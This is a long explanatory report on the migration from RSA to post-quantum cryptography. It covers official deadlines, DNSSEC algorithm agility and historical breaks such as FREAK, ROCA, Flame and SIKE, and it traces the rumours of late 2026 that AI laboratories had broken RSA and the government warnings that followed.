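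No single company can do the same for signatures. Goldberg and Voci, in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, list what has to upgrade together: clients, servers, certificate authorities, transparency logs, browsers and the root stores that hold trusted keys. Signatures were also less urgent, since new ones don't protect recorded traffic.

### What internet scans can't see

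An internet scan finds publicly reachable machines and reads their certificates. It can't count code-signing keys, because the private key is usually in a developer's hardware module and the public key is inside the products that check the signatures. It also misses company networks behind firewalls, car and factory controllers, and archives of encrypted mail and backups, which aren't served publicly.

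RSA is probably more common in business systems than on the web. Tom's Hardware notes that businesses adopt new standards later than consumer software does, particularly in aviation, healthcare and industrial control. The security company QuSecure told MeriTalk that products often come with their own cryptographic code, so an organization has to update each one separately.

A guide for government buyers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA gives some indirect evidence of how fast RSA is being replaced. It lists web browsers, web servers, cloud platforms and messaging software as products in which post-quantum cryptography is already widely available. Routers, firewalls, mail servers, hardware security modules and the software that runs certificate authorities are still "transitioning", according to Goldberg and Voci. Many of these products make or protect digital signatures, so an organization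 that wanted to stop signing with RSA today might have trouble buying the equipment.

### Official deadlines

On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which set the main US deadlines. *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (Embedded Computing Design, 2026) defines a high-impact system as one rated "high" for confidentiality, integrity or availability. Goldberg and Voci explain that a "high" rating means a breach could lead to deaths or major financial damage. High-value assets include databases with millions of federal employees' records.

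Two days later, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo giving agencies 120 days to submit migration plans. MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* reports that these plans must cover priorities, milestones, staff and funding. Agencies must also prioritize replacing or shutting down systems that can't run the new schemes.

| Timetable | Dates | Applies to |
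|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | High-value assets and high-impact systems of federal agencies |
| OMB memo | Remaining systems by 2035 | Federal agencies |
| Planned US purchasing rules | Post-quantum standards by the end of 2030 | Certain federal contractors, once the rules are final |
| NSA timetable of 2022 | Between 2030 and 2033 | US national security systems |
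| UK guidance | Planning by 2028, high-priority systems by 2031, the rest by 2035 | A recommendation to organizations |

The order sets no deadline for private companies outside this list, including most owners of power grids, hospitals and banks. It only tells agencies to assist operators of critical infrastructure. The contractor rules may still affect companies the order doesn't cover, because a manufacturer that adds ML-DSA for the government will probably sell the same product to everyone else.

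In October NIST published a roadmap for the transition to post-quantum encryption. *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (Dille, 2026) says it is meant to help organizations turn the existing standards into a plan. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) says it also covers how agencies can prioritize their most sensitive systems. Dille's report appeared on 27 October, five days after the agencies' own plans were due.

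The new US dates are earlier than the previous target of 2035, which FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* attributes to a 2022 memo from the Biden administration. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, told FedScoop that even 2031 was "too late".

News from late November and early December 2026 has changed company plans more than government ones. Biometric Update reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre left its guidance unchanged after Anthropic's lattice papers, and MeriTalk gave the same US dates as before. The joint US statement of 2 December called for rapid modernization.

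Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027 the next day, citing AI-accelerated research. According to IT Masters Mag's *Cloudflare adelanta a 2027 su criptografía poscuántica*, all key components, including Cloudflare's internal certificate authority, should support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2026. Remote logins and the tokens that programs use to identify themselves should follow by mid-2027.

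Cloudflare is still moving to lattice schemes, and Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) treats Anthropic's results as no practical threat to them.

### A sudden break would not fit these plans

The timetables suit a threat that people can anticipate. In April Cloudflare reasoned that the first quantum computers would be scarce and expensive, so attackers would use them on long-lived keys such as root certificates and code-signing keys. Defenders can therefore replace those keys first. With a classical method that needed little computing power, an attacker wouldn't have to choose which keys to factor. A forgotten RSA login key on an unimportant server would be as easy to factor as a root key, and one such key can be enough to get into a network.

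The deadlines are also in the wrong order for defending against a factoring break. An agency that moves its web server from X25519 to a hybrid key exchange by 2030 gains no protection against factoring. If the server keeps an RSA certificate until 2031, an attacker who can factor the key can impersonate the server until then.

Some of the planning carries over. An organization that finishes the migration will also be safe from a factoring break. Replacing long-lived keys first makes sense against either threat, because those keys take the longest to change.

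The official timetables retire RSA and elliptic curves together, which is the right response to the threat of a quantum computer. But the plans include no fallback, such as moving RSA signatures to elliptic curves, for a break in RSA alone.

### Switching the old scheme off

The executive order tells agencies to "transition" but doesn't define the word. Goldberg and Voci point out that a system could support the new schemes, prefer them, or refuse everything else, and that only refusing everything else stops an attacker from forcing a connection back to the old scheme.

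Likewise, a company gains nothing by giving its server an ML-DSA certificate if its employees' laptops still accept RSA signatures. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* therefore tells customers to stop trusting the old schemes after they add the new ones.

A company can refuse RSA and elliptic curves on machines it controls, but a public website can't do so without losing visitors who have old browsers. Cloudflare suggests a signal modelled on HSTS, which a site uses to tell browsers to make only encrypted connections in future. The new signal would tell them to insist on a post-quantum certificate. If it works like HSTS, it wouldn't protect first-time visitors unless their browser came with a built-in list of sites that require such certificates. After switching off the old scheme, an organization also has to replace every password and access token sent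 over connections that relied on it.

### Preparing before a break

Governments and security companies usually recommend starting with an inventory. The executive order gives CISA and NIST until March 2027 to define a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the algorithms and cryptographic software inside a product. Goldberg and Voci warn against waiting for a complete inventory, which can take a whole purchasing cycle to produce and may be out of date when it is finished. It also lists keys without their purpose, so an entry for RSA-2048 might refer to a test server or to the key that signs updates for every customer. They would start by asking what an attacker could do with each system.

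An organization preparing for a factoring break should start its inventory with the RSA keys that let someone install software, log in as an administrator or certify other keys. The public keys stored in devices matter as much as the private keys the organization holds, because they determine which signatures a device will accept.

Short-lived certificates help an organization replace keys quickly. Industry rules have limited new public website certificates to 200 days since March 2026, and many sites already renew theirs automatically. If RSA failed, a site with automatic renewal could get an elliptic-curve certificate within minutes, if its certificate authority could handle the surge in requests. But even a one-week certificate would not stop an attacker who could factor its key in ten minutes.

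Devices in the field need a second signature scheme before RSA is broken. A manufacturer can build in both an RSA key and an SLH-DSA key, set the device to require both signatures, and later remove RSA with an update that carries both.

Biometric Update reports that NIST's June drafts for federal identity cards also include both conventional and post-quantum credentials. The aim is compatibility, so a door reader that still accepts the conventional credential alone would get no extra protection.

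Some equipment can't support a second cryptographic scheme alongside RSA. Goldberg and Voci suggest sending its traffic through a post-quantum encrypted tunnel or isolating the equipment from the internet. The tunnel helps against factoring only if its two ends authenticate each other without RSA.

### Crypto-agility in the domain name system

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* describes one common design, in which a program calls a separate layer of software to encrypt data and a central policy sets the algorithm. DNSSEC, the system of signatures on domain names, has similar flexibility built into its protocol, but it shows that flexibility in the design isn't enough.

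Each DNSSEC signature has a number that identifies its algorithm. RSA with SHA-256 is number 8, the elliptic curve P-256 is 13, and ML-DSA-44 recently became 18. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can therefore support a new algorithm without changes to the rest of the system. Cloudflare's public resolver 1.1.1.1 began checking ML-DSA-44 signatures in September 2026, according to Neuteboom and Westerbaan's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*.

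The first difficulty was the size of the signatures. DNS answers often travel over UDP, which works best when a message fits in one packet, and many servers limit these answers to 1,232 bytes. An ML-DSA-44 signature alone is almost twice that size. The server therefore sends a shortened reply, and the resolver asks again over TCP, which can carry longer messages. In Cloudflare's published test, the full reply was 2,563 bytes and arrived in about 21 milliseconds.

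The second difficulty is that domains will have to publish old and new signatures side by side for years. By default, a resolver should accept an answer if any one chain of signatures is valid. Suppose example.com publishes both RSA and ML-DSA signatures. An attacker who has factored the RSA key can send a false address with only an RSA signature, and a resolver following the default will accept it, even if it supports ML-DSA.

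The operator of .com publishes signed fingerprints of example.com's keys, along with their algorithm numbers. If Cloudflare's resolver, 1.1.1.1, finds number 18 (ML-DSA) among them, it rejects any answer that lacks a valid ML-DSA chain. Older resolvers can still use the RSA signature.

The attacker would then forge the list. The root of the system still signs with 2,048-bit RSA, so an attacker who factored its key could create new keys for .com and use them to sign a list that omits number 18. Changing example.com's keys more often wouldn't prevent this. The defence is complete only when every level up to the root signs with ML-DSA and resolvers have installed the new root key.

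These signatures protect only 0.57% of queries today, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026*. But on 3 July 2026 a fault in the signatures for Albania's .al domain made government, bank and media sites unreachable for anyone whose resolver checked them, as Cloudflare reports, and Germany's .de had a similar failure two months earlier. If operators had to replace the root's RSA key in a hurry, the same kind of mistake could affect every domain at once for users of those resolvers.

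## Earlier cryptographic failures and how long repair took

After some of the failures described here, the people responsible issued a fix within days, but weak keys and algorithms often stayed in use for years. Several of the cases involve factored RSA keys, and the others involve broken hash functions or key-exchange schemes that experts had trusted.

### Calculator keys

Texas Instruments' graphing calculators check for the company's RSA signature before loading an operating system. On 30 July 2009 a hobbyist, Benjamin Moody, posted the two primes of the 512-bit signing key for the TI-83 Plus, according to *TI-83 Plus OS Signing Key Cracked* (Michael, 2009). He had run free number field sieve software on one dual-core PC for 1,745 hours (just under 73 days). *512 bit RSA key used for TI 83+ auth cracked* (Lloyd, 2009) quotes Moody as saying he spent most of that time waiting for it to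 finish.

Lloyd thought this might be the first time anyone had publicly factored a 512-bit modulus to break a system in use, and not just to demonstrate progress. The key had been too short from the start, since researchers first factored a 512-bit challenge number in 1999, the year the TI-83 Plus went on sale. *Texas Instruments Signing Keys Broken* (2009) reports that within weeks of Moody's post, other hobbyists had pooled their computers and factored the keys for the TI-89, the TI-92 Plus and several more models.

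Anyone could now sign an operating system for these calculators, and the main effect was that owners ran their own software on them. Texas Instruments responded with legal letters. IEEE Spectrum's *For Texas Instruments, Calculator Hackers Don't Add Up* (2009) reports that the programmer Brandon Wilson reluctantly took down his links to the key, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the law allowed this kind of tinkering. The letters couldn't make the primes secret again. In *EFF Warns Texas Instruments to Stop Harassing Calculator Hobbyists*, Gilmore (2009) understood the public key to be in the calculator's boot ROM, so the company had no obvious way to replace it in calculators it had already sold.

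### Export keys

In the 1990s, US export rules limited RSA encryption keys in software sold abroad to 512 bits. The designers of SSL, the forerunner of TLS, therefore let a browser and a server agree to use a weak "export" key. The government relaxed the rules in 2000 and browsers stopped requesting export keys, but many servers kept offering them.

*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) showed that this leftover was dangerous. Several TLS libraries, including Apple's and the one in Android, had a bug that made them accept an export key they hadn't asked for. In the resulting attack, called FREAK, an attacker in the network path changes the browser's request for ordinary RSA into a request for export RSA. The server sends a weak 512-bit key, signed with its strong long-term key, and the browser encrypts its secret with the weak key. The attacker factors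 the weak key and reads the secret.

The codes that the two sides exchange at the end of the handshake don't expose the change, because an attacker who has the secret can compute the right ones.

According to Matthew Green's blog post *Attack of the week* (2015), Nadia Heninger factored 512-bit keys for the demonstration on rented Amazon machines, each in about 7.5 hours and for $104. No browser waits that long for a reply, but many servers generated one export key at startup and reused it for days, so an attacker could factor the key first and intercept connections afterwards.

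Beurdouche and colleagues reported that more than a quarter of HTTPS servers still supported export keys. *Attack of the week* gives a figure of 36.7% for the 14 million sites with certificates that browsers trusted. The sites supporting export keys included the NSA's website and the FBI's page for submitting tips.

OpenSSL had a fix in January 2015, before the public announcement on 3 March. Apple and Microsoft released theirs on 9 and 10 March. Repair was quick because programmers only had to remove a feature nobody needed. However, many older Android phones no longer received updates, and the weak keys had remained available for 15 years after the export rules ended.

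### Keys that share a prime

Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, recovered thousands of RSA private keys by looking for moduli with a prime in common. Take two of the toy moduli from earlier, 3233 and 1961. Euclid's algorithm gives

$$3233 = 1961 + 1272,\qquad 1961 = 1272 + 689,\qquad 1272 = 689 + 583,$$

$$689 = 583 + 106,\qquad 583 = 5 \times 106 + 53,\qquad 106 = 2 \times 53.$$

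The last remainder before zero is 53, so 53 divides both moduli. Dividing gives $3233 = 53 \times 61$ and $1961 = 53 \times 37$. For two 1,024-bit moduli, the same calculation takes about 15 microseconds.

The team had about 11.2 million moduli, mostly from scans of the whole internet. Checking each of the some 60 trillion pairs separately would have taken 30 years. Instead, they used a method by Daniel Bernstein that finds the greatest common divisor of each modulus and the product of all the others. With 1649 as a third toy modulus, the product $1961 \times 1649$ leaves remainder 689 on division by 3233, and $\gcd(3233, 689) = 53$. Doing the same for 1649 gives 1, so it shares no prime with the others.

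The full computation took 1.3 hours on a rented machine and cost about five dollars. It factored 16,717 public keys used by 0.50% of the TLS hosts the team had scanned.

Nearly all the weak keys belonged to routers, firewalls and similar devices. Such a device often generates its key when someone first switches it on, before it has collected any unpredictable data. Two devices of the same model can then generate the same first prime but different second primes, because differences in the clock or in network traffic make their random numbers diverge in between. One line of IBM management cards used only nine primes, so it could produce 36 different moduli.

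Anyone could have repeated the scan, but ordinary websites were hardly affected. Certificate authorities that browsers trust had signed only two of the factorable certificates, and both had expired. But an attacker in the network path could have impersonated a firewall's login page and captured the administrator's password.

The repair went badly. In *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (2016), Hastings, Fried and Heninger followed the same kinds of device for years afterwards. Only five of the 37 manufacturers that the 2012 team told about weak RSA keys published a security advisory. Linux developers changed the system's random number generator in July 2012, about five months after the discovery became public, but the change did little for devices already in use.

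Juniper, whose firewalls made up most of the vulnerable devices in 2012, announced a fix that April, but the number of its vulnerable devices online kept rising for two more years. Of the roughly 34,000 internet addresses where vulnerable keys appeared during the study period, only 1,100 later switched to a sound key. The biggest drop came in April 2014, when news broke of Heartbleed, an unrelated bug in OpenSSL. Nearly 30,000 Juniper devices disappeared from the scans, probably because their owners had disconnected them or blocked outside access. In April 2016 the scans still showed 59,628 vulnerable hosts of all makes, and Huawei and others had released new products with the same flaw.

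Later surveys disagree about how common shared factors are, partly because they collected different keys. *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*, a vendor study, found that 1 in 172 keys from internet scans shared a factor, but only 5 in a sample of 100 million certificates from public logs did. SandboxAQ's *Surveying public keys used on the Internet* found no such keys except those from an old bug in Debian Linux.

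Researchers still find other faults in key generation. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes RSA keys with long runs of zero bits, which let researchers recover 603 private keys. They traced one pattern to file-transfer software that had generated weak keys as late as December 2023. On Android, *DROIDCCT* (2026) reports just 94 weak keys among 505 million, but most of the 94 came from secure hardware with outdated firmware.

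### MD5 and Flame

Signing software signs only a document's hash, so a signature on one document is also valid for any other document with the same hash. In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions (pairs of inputs with the same hash) for MD5, a hash function that certificate authorities were using.

By December 2008, Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and others could exploit the weakness in MD5 in practice. They used 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to make two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one for an ordinary website and one that gave its holder the powers of a certificate authority. A commercial authority signed the first, and they copied its signature to the second. They could then have issued certificates for any website. The authority stopped using MD5 the day they announced the attack.

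A Microsoft licensing service for remote-desktop software issued certificates automatically and still used MD5. Flame was spying malware found on about a thousand computers, mostly in the Middle East. Its creators obtained one of these certificates and moved its signature to a certificate that could sign Windows programs. An infected computer then posed as a Windows Update server to other machines on its local network, and they installed Flame as if it were a genuine update.

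The attack was expensive because the forgers had to predict the certificate's serial number, which depended on the exact millisecond when the service issued it. Sotirov estimated the computing cost at about 200,000 dollars. Stevens analysed the forged certificate and found that its makers had used an unpublished collision method. The certificate dated from February 2010, so the forgers had been able to forge Microsoft's signature for more than two years before anyone noticed.

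Researchers announced Flame on 28 May 2012, and Microsoft stopped trusting the certificates behind the forgery on 3 June. Windows didn't start blocking MD5 certificates from public authorities automatically until February 2014, almost ten years after Wang's collisions.

### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

Chips made by the German company Infineon generated RSA keys that were much easier to factor than their length suggested. Researchers led from Masaryk University in Brno discovered this in January 2017 and named the flaw ROCA. To save time, Infineon's software generated only primes of the form

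$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M),$$

where $M$ is a product of small primes. For a 2,048-bit key, $M$ has 971 bits and $p$ has 1,024, so $k$ has only about 53.

This structure is visible in the public key. Every power of 65537 leaves a remainder of 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37, so a ROCA modulus does too. About one in twelve ordinary moduli also passes this test, but almost none passes the equivalent tests for many other small primes as well. An attacker could therefore tell almost instantly which keys were weak.

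Coppersmith's method recovers $p$ from its remainder on division by a number about half as long as $p$. Since $M$ is nearly twice as long as the method needs, the researchers replaced it with a smaller divisor that left far fewer possible remainders, and tried those one by one. They estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 core-years and cost 20,000 to 40,000 dollars. Factoring RSA-250, a number less than half as long, took about twenty times as much computing time.

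The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017 and waited until 16 October to announce it publicly, so that manufacturers could prepare updates. The affected chips were in laptops, login tokens and about 750,000 identity cards in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people. Estonians use these cards to sign contracts and log in to government services.

Estonia learned of the problem on 30 August and told the public on 5 September. It first closed its public directory of card keys, because an attacker needs the public key. Based on the researchers' cost estimates, breaking every card would have cost 15 to 30 billion dollars, so a mass attack was unlikely. But a forger could have targeted a minister or a company director.

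The chips could also use elliptic curves, which the flaw did not affect. Estonia wrote software that created new elliptic-curve keys on the existing cards, and many people could run it at home. On 3 November, the week the researchers presented the full attack, the government suspended the certificates of cards that hadn't been updated. Demand overloaded the renewal service, so doctors and officials updated first. Cardholders had until the end of March 2018 to update, seven months after the first warning. No one is publicly known to have forged an Estonian signature this way.

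### SIKE

On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE, a post-quantum scheme for key establishment, to the fourth round of its competition as a possible later standard. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered secret keys for SIKE's full-size parameters. Breaking the smallest version took about an hour on a single processor core, and breaking the largest took about 21 hours.

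In SIKE, each party follows a secret chain of small steps from one elliptic curve to another and publishes the final curve. In the smallest version, one party's chain has 137 steps with about three choices at each, which gives about $3^{137}$, or $2^{217}$, possible chains. An attacker could not try them all, and even the best earlier attacks were far too slow.

To agree on a key, the parties also had to publish where their chains sent certain points. Castryck and Decru combined that information with a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to test a guess for the next step without knowing the rest of the chain. A few hundred tests are enough to recover the whole chain. Kani's theorem was 14 years older than the key exchange on which SIKE was based, but cryptographers hadn't connected the two.

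The designers soon acknowledged that SIKE was insecure, and it never became a standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* points out that the attack relies on the extra points and does not show that the general problem of finding such chains is easy. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on some real browser connections in 2019, but they combined it with X25519, so breaking SIKE alone would not decrypt those sessions.

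### Which case comes closest to a factoring break

In each of these failures, less deployed authentication depended on the broken scheme than depends on RSA. Around the end of 2008, about 14% of website certificates had MD5 signatures. In the UK survey of 2026, 64% had RSA signatures.

| Case | Cost of the attack | Who could use it | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments, 2009 | 73 days on one PC | Anyone with a calculator, once the primes were public | No known repair for calculators already sold |
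| Shared primes, 2012 | 5 dollars for 16,717 keys | Anyone who could scan the internet | 5 months for the Linux fix; about 60,000 hosts still vulnerable after 4 years |
| MD5 and Flame, 2012 | About 200,000 dollars | A well-funded attacker with unpublished mathematics | 6 days for the forged certificate; nearly 10 years to block MD5 in Windows |
| FREAK, 2015 | 104 dollars per server key | An attacker in the network path | About a week for Apple and Microsoft after the announcement |
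| ROCA, 2017 | 20,000 to 40,000 dollars per 2,048-bit key | Anyone with the public key and the money | 8 months' notice for manufacturers; 7 months to update Estonia's cards |
| SIKE, 2022 | 1 to 21 hours on one core | Anyone with the public key | Abandoned, with almost nothing deployed to repair |

SIKE is the closest precedent for the suddenness of a factoring break. It went from serious candidate to useless in 25 days, through known mathematics and on an ordinary computer. But its underlying key exchange was only 11 years old and few specialists had studied it, whereas mathematicians have been trying to break RSA since 1977. An RSA public key also contains nothing like the extra points that made the attack possible. And SIKE only established keys, so breaking it would not have let anyone forge a certificate or a software update. (HAWK, the signature scheme withdrawn after Claude's attack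 in 2026, was likewise only a candidate.)

The forged updates in Flame are the best guide to what an attacker might do with a factored signing key. Flame's makers needed Microsoft's server to sign something for them, whereas an attacker who can factor needs only the public key. The Flame attack also worked only where a signer used MD5, so Microsoft could send out its repair under signatures that were still secure. After a factoring break, an attacker could forge the signature on the repair as well.

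ROCA is the closest precedent for emergency replacement. Estonia had to change the keys of more than half a million people while they were using them, which took seven months despite advantages that the owners of most RSA devices would lack. The flaw affected only keys generated by Infineon's software, so other RSA keys remained secure, and each attack was expensive. Estonia also knew who held every card, and the chips already supported a safe alternative.

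## Claims that RSA has been broken, and how to test them

Several people have claimed they could break RSA-2048, but none has published the factors of the 2,048-bit challenge number. The rumour of November 2026 was harder to dismiss than the earlier claims, because well-informed researchers repeated parts of it and AI laboratories did have unpublished results about cryptography. One of those results turned out to be about lattices. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed they have others, but they haven't named the schemes affected.

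### Claims that failed at larger sizes

In 2021 the German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr posted a preprint claiming to have destroyed RSA. His method was meant to construct smooth numbers directly, by finding lattice points close to a chosen target, instead of sieving for them. Léo Ducas, a lattice specialist, soon implemented the method and found that it produced almost none of the relations it needed. Bruce Schneier also warned that it fails for larger numbers, according to SC Magazine's *Chinese researchers report breakthrough in quantum computing*.

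A Chinese team revived Schnorr's idea in December 2022 and ran part of the lattice search on a quantum processor. The team factored a 48-bit number with 10 qubits and estimated that 372 qubits would be enough to factor RSA-2048. In Tech Monitor's *Have Chinese scientists really cracked RSA encryption with a quantum computer?*, Ali Kaafarani of the security company PQShield objected that the estimate covered the number of qubits but not the running time. The team conceded that any quantum speed-up was unclear.

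Naked Security's *RSA crypto cracked?* (2023) illustrates factoring with the product 15538213 × 16860433 = 261980999226229, which also has 48 bits. A laptop can find the smaller factor in a fraction of a second by trying fewer than eight million odd numbers.

In 2023 Ed Gerck, a scientist who had developed his own replacement for RSA, wrote on LinkedIn that a smartphone could crack RSA-2048. He shared only an abstract, and Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey thought its proofs were "definitely in question", according to Tom's Hardware's *Scientist Claims Quantum RSA-2048 Encryption Cracking Breakthrough*. Gerck could have settled the matter by publishing the two prime factors of the RSA-2048 challenge number.

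Other headlines claimed that China had cracked RSA with a quantum annealer, a machine built for optimization problems. SlashGear's *What Is RSA Encryption, And Did China Really Break It?* explains that researchers at Shanghai University factored a 22-bit number. The smaller factor of such a number is below 2,048, so there are only 309 primes to try.

The "JVG algorithm" of March 2026 was supposed to need far less quantum hardware than Shor's algorithm. It calculates the powers on an ordinary computer instead of a quantum one, but for a 2,048-bit modulus that computer would have to calculate exponentially many of them.

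Factoring one small number is poor evidence for a new method, because trial division can do it too. A better demonstration would factor numbers of different sizes, for example 200, 250 and 300 bits, and report the time for each. Trial division can't factor numbers that large, but a good quadratic sieve can do it easily. The growth in the new method's running time would show whether it could eventually compete with the sieve.

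Sometimes the overstatement starts with a paper's title. The paper that lowered the quantum estimate to 100,000 qubits originally had a title about "breaking RSA-2048". Aaronson told its authors to change the title because journalists would think that somebody had already broken RSA-2048.

### The rumour of November 2026

Anthropic privately showed its lattice results to several cryptographers in November, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). Other researchers heard of the results after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Rumours appeared on social media at about the same time. In Khaama Press' *Elon Musk Raises Fears of AI Breaking RSA-2048 Encryption*, Alex Thorn, head of research at the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy Digital, dates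 them to around 15 November. The rumours were first about the cryptography behind cryptocurrencies and only later about RSA. A true report about lattices could easily have turned into an unsupported one about factoring as people passed it on, but nobody has traced the steps.

The most quoted person was Scott Aaronson, who once worked at OpenAI. On 24 November he commented on his blog that he had repeatedly heard that OpenAI and Anthropic had "Factoring in P", a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but that he couldn't judge how reliable this was. iXBT's *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later crossed the comment out and asked readers not to cite it as confirmation. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos que afectarían el cifrado de internet* (2026) reports that he also said that what he considered almost certain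 was far from a fast factoring method.

The next day Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, called himself "virtually certain" that the laboratories were withholding "one or more bombshells" in cryptanalysis, though he was much less confident about what they were. Just before that, he had predicted that some of the algorithms AI was about to discover would break systems in use. Many readers combined the two remarks and concluded that a laboratory could already break such systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks much of the early alarm came from misreading Aaronson.

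According to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’*, Charles Guillemet of Ledger had heard of three breakthroughs, in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE, a lattice problem closely related to the one behind ML-KEM. Only the Ring-LWE breakthrough has since appeared in a published paper, and Guillemet didn't believe the other two. In Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026), he predicts that no attack on an ordinary computer will break RSA or elliptic curves at the key sizes people use.

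On 27 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call*, through an imagined phone call with a financial journalist, that he had specific information about a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, which would not put any deployed system in imminent danger. He had also heard rumours of dangerous breaks but had no specific information about them. He took the rumours seriously for two reasons, neither of which is evidence about factoring in particular: earlier rumours about the laboratories' mathematics had proved right, and he thought it would take "astonishing" luck for every current protocol to survive the new AI systems.

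The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase published its own assessment on 28 November. Mediasat reports that Coinbase understood the rumours to be mainly about polynomial-time factoring and had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat.

That weekend a website appeared for the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members include Dan Boneh, Matthew Green and Nadia Heninger. The group advises on how to disclose a break, inform the people affected and prepare for one. At about 3:30 a.m. US Eastern time on Sunday, Steve Weis of Anthropic posted a link to the site on X with only the group's name. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, and some X users took it as a hint that Anthropic was about to announce a major finding, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis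 replied that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he wasn't announcing anything. CIRG did not say how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

On the same Sunday, the app developer Franz Bruckhoff posted that an AI laboratory was rumoured to have cracked RSA-2048. Elon Musk replied, "I've heard this from a few people," without naming them or giving evidence. Musk's reply made the rumour much better known, but it is weak support because those people may all have heard it from the same source.

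Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told Reuters on Monday, 30 November, that it was reviewing the claim, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*. The announcement showed only that officials thought the claim worth examining. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the speculation irresponsible and argued that a real break would be a major security crisis, according to Freedom Bunker. That would be true if criminals had the method, but a laboratory that kept it secret could break RSA without causing a visible crisis.

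Also on Monday, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said that he had a copy of Anthropic's forthcoming result and that it did "not concern RSA". Anthropic released its four lattice papers at about six that evening. It had concluded that the main method could not threaten widely deployed systems. Three independent researchers who had read the paper in advance told NPR that the attack was completely impractical. According to NPR, the attack would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

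CIRG published its first statement the same evening. Its members judged that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards and advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum schemes. They reasoned that a delay would leave people relying on RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer can break. They also recommended using the highest security level that each application can support, and asked NIST to standardize more schemes based on different designs.

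Anthropic's papers fit Aaronson's description of 27 November well, since they were a major advance in theory but did not endanger any system in use. They neither confirmed nor refuted the rumour about factoring, because they dealt with a different problem.

### The warnings of December

On Wednesday, 2 December, the US government issued two documents that were easy to confuse. One was an NSA advisory for operators of national security systems. The other was a shorter joint statement from the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

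The NSA told operators to move to quantum-resistant schemes immediately. Its reasons included progress in quantum computing and Anthropic's lattice research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that operators also faced a 1 January deadline under the agency's list of approved algorithms. The advisory alone would not have shown that anyone had found a new weakness.

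In the joint statement, the agencies confirmed that US AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies didn't name the affected cryptography. They saw no "immediate and widespread" threat, but expected criminals and foreign adversaries to eventually get AI models with similar abilities. Anthropic, AWS, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the notice in a brief statement of their own.

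The agencies' wording did not fit the lattice papers well, since Anthropic had said those papers had no practical consequences for today's systems. The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the new discovery was separate. Many people still guessed wrong about what had prompted the warnings. Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks, for example, told Infosecurity Magazine that he thought it was the RSA rumour. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. By then two governments had confirmed that some evidence existed, though none of it was public.

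Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from the elliptic curve P-256, according to Zvi's timeline. Chrome will still accept certificate authorities that use RSA. This would be a strange choice if Google knew of an attack on RSA-2048 that took little computation, so it counts somewhat against the rumour. How much it counts depends on what the laboratories had told Google, which isn't public.

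A day later the investor Martin Shkreli claimed, as a prank, that someone had proved P = BQP. If P = BQP, ordinary computers could solve in polynomial time every problem that quantum computers can, including factoring. Mark Chen of OpenAI denied that such a proof existed. His denial doesn't rule out a fast factoring method, because factoring could be easy for ordinary computers even if some other problems that quantum computers solve quickly are not.

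Zvi wrote that unpublished findings at both companies, separate from the lattice papers, triggered the government's warnings. The links in the LessWrong version of his post show that he relied on reports in the Financial Times and The Information. The companies confirmed the claim on 5 December.

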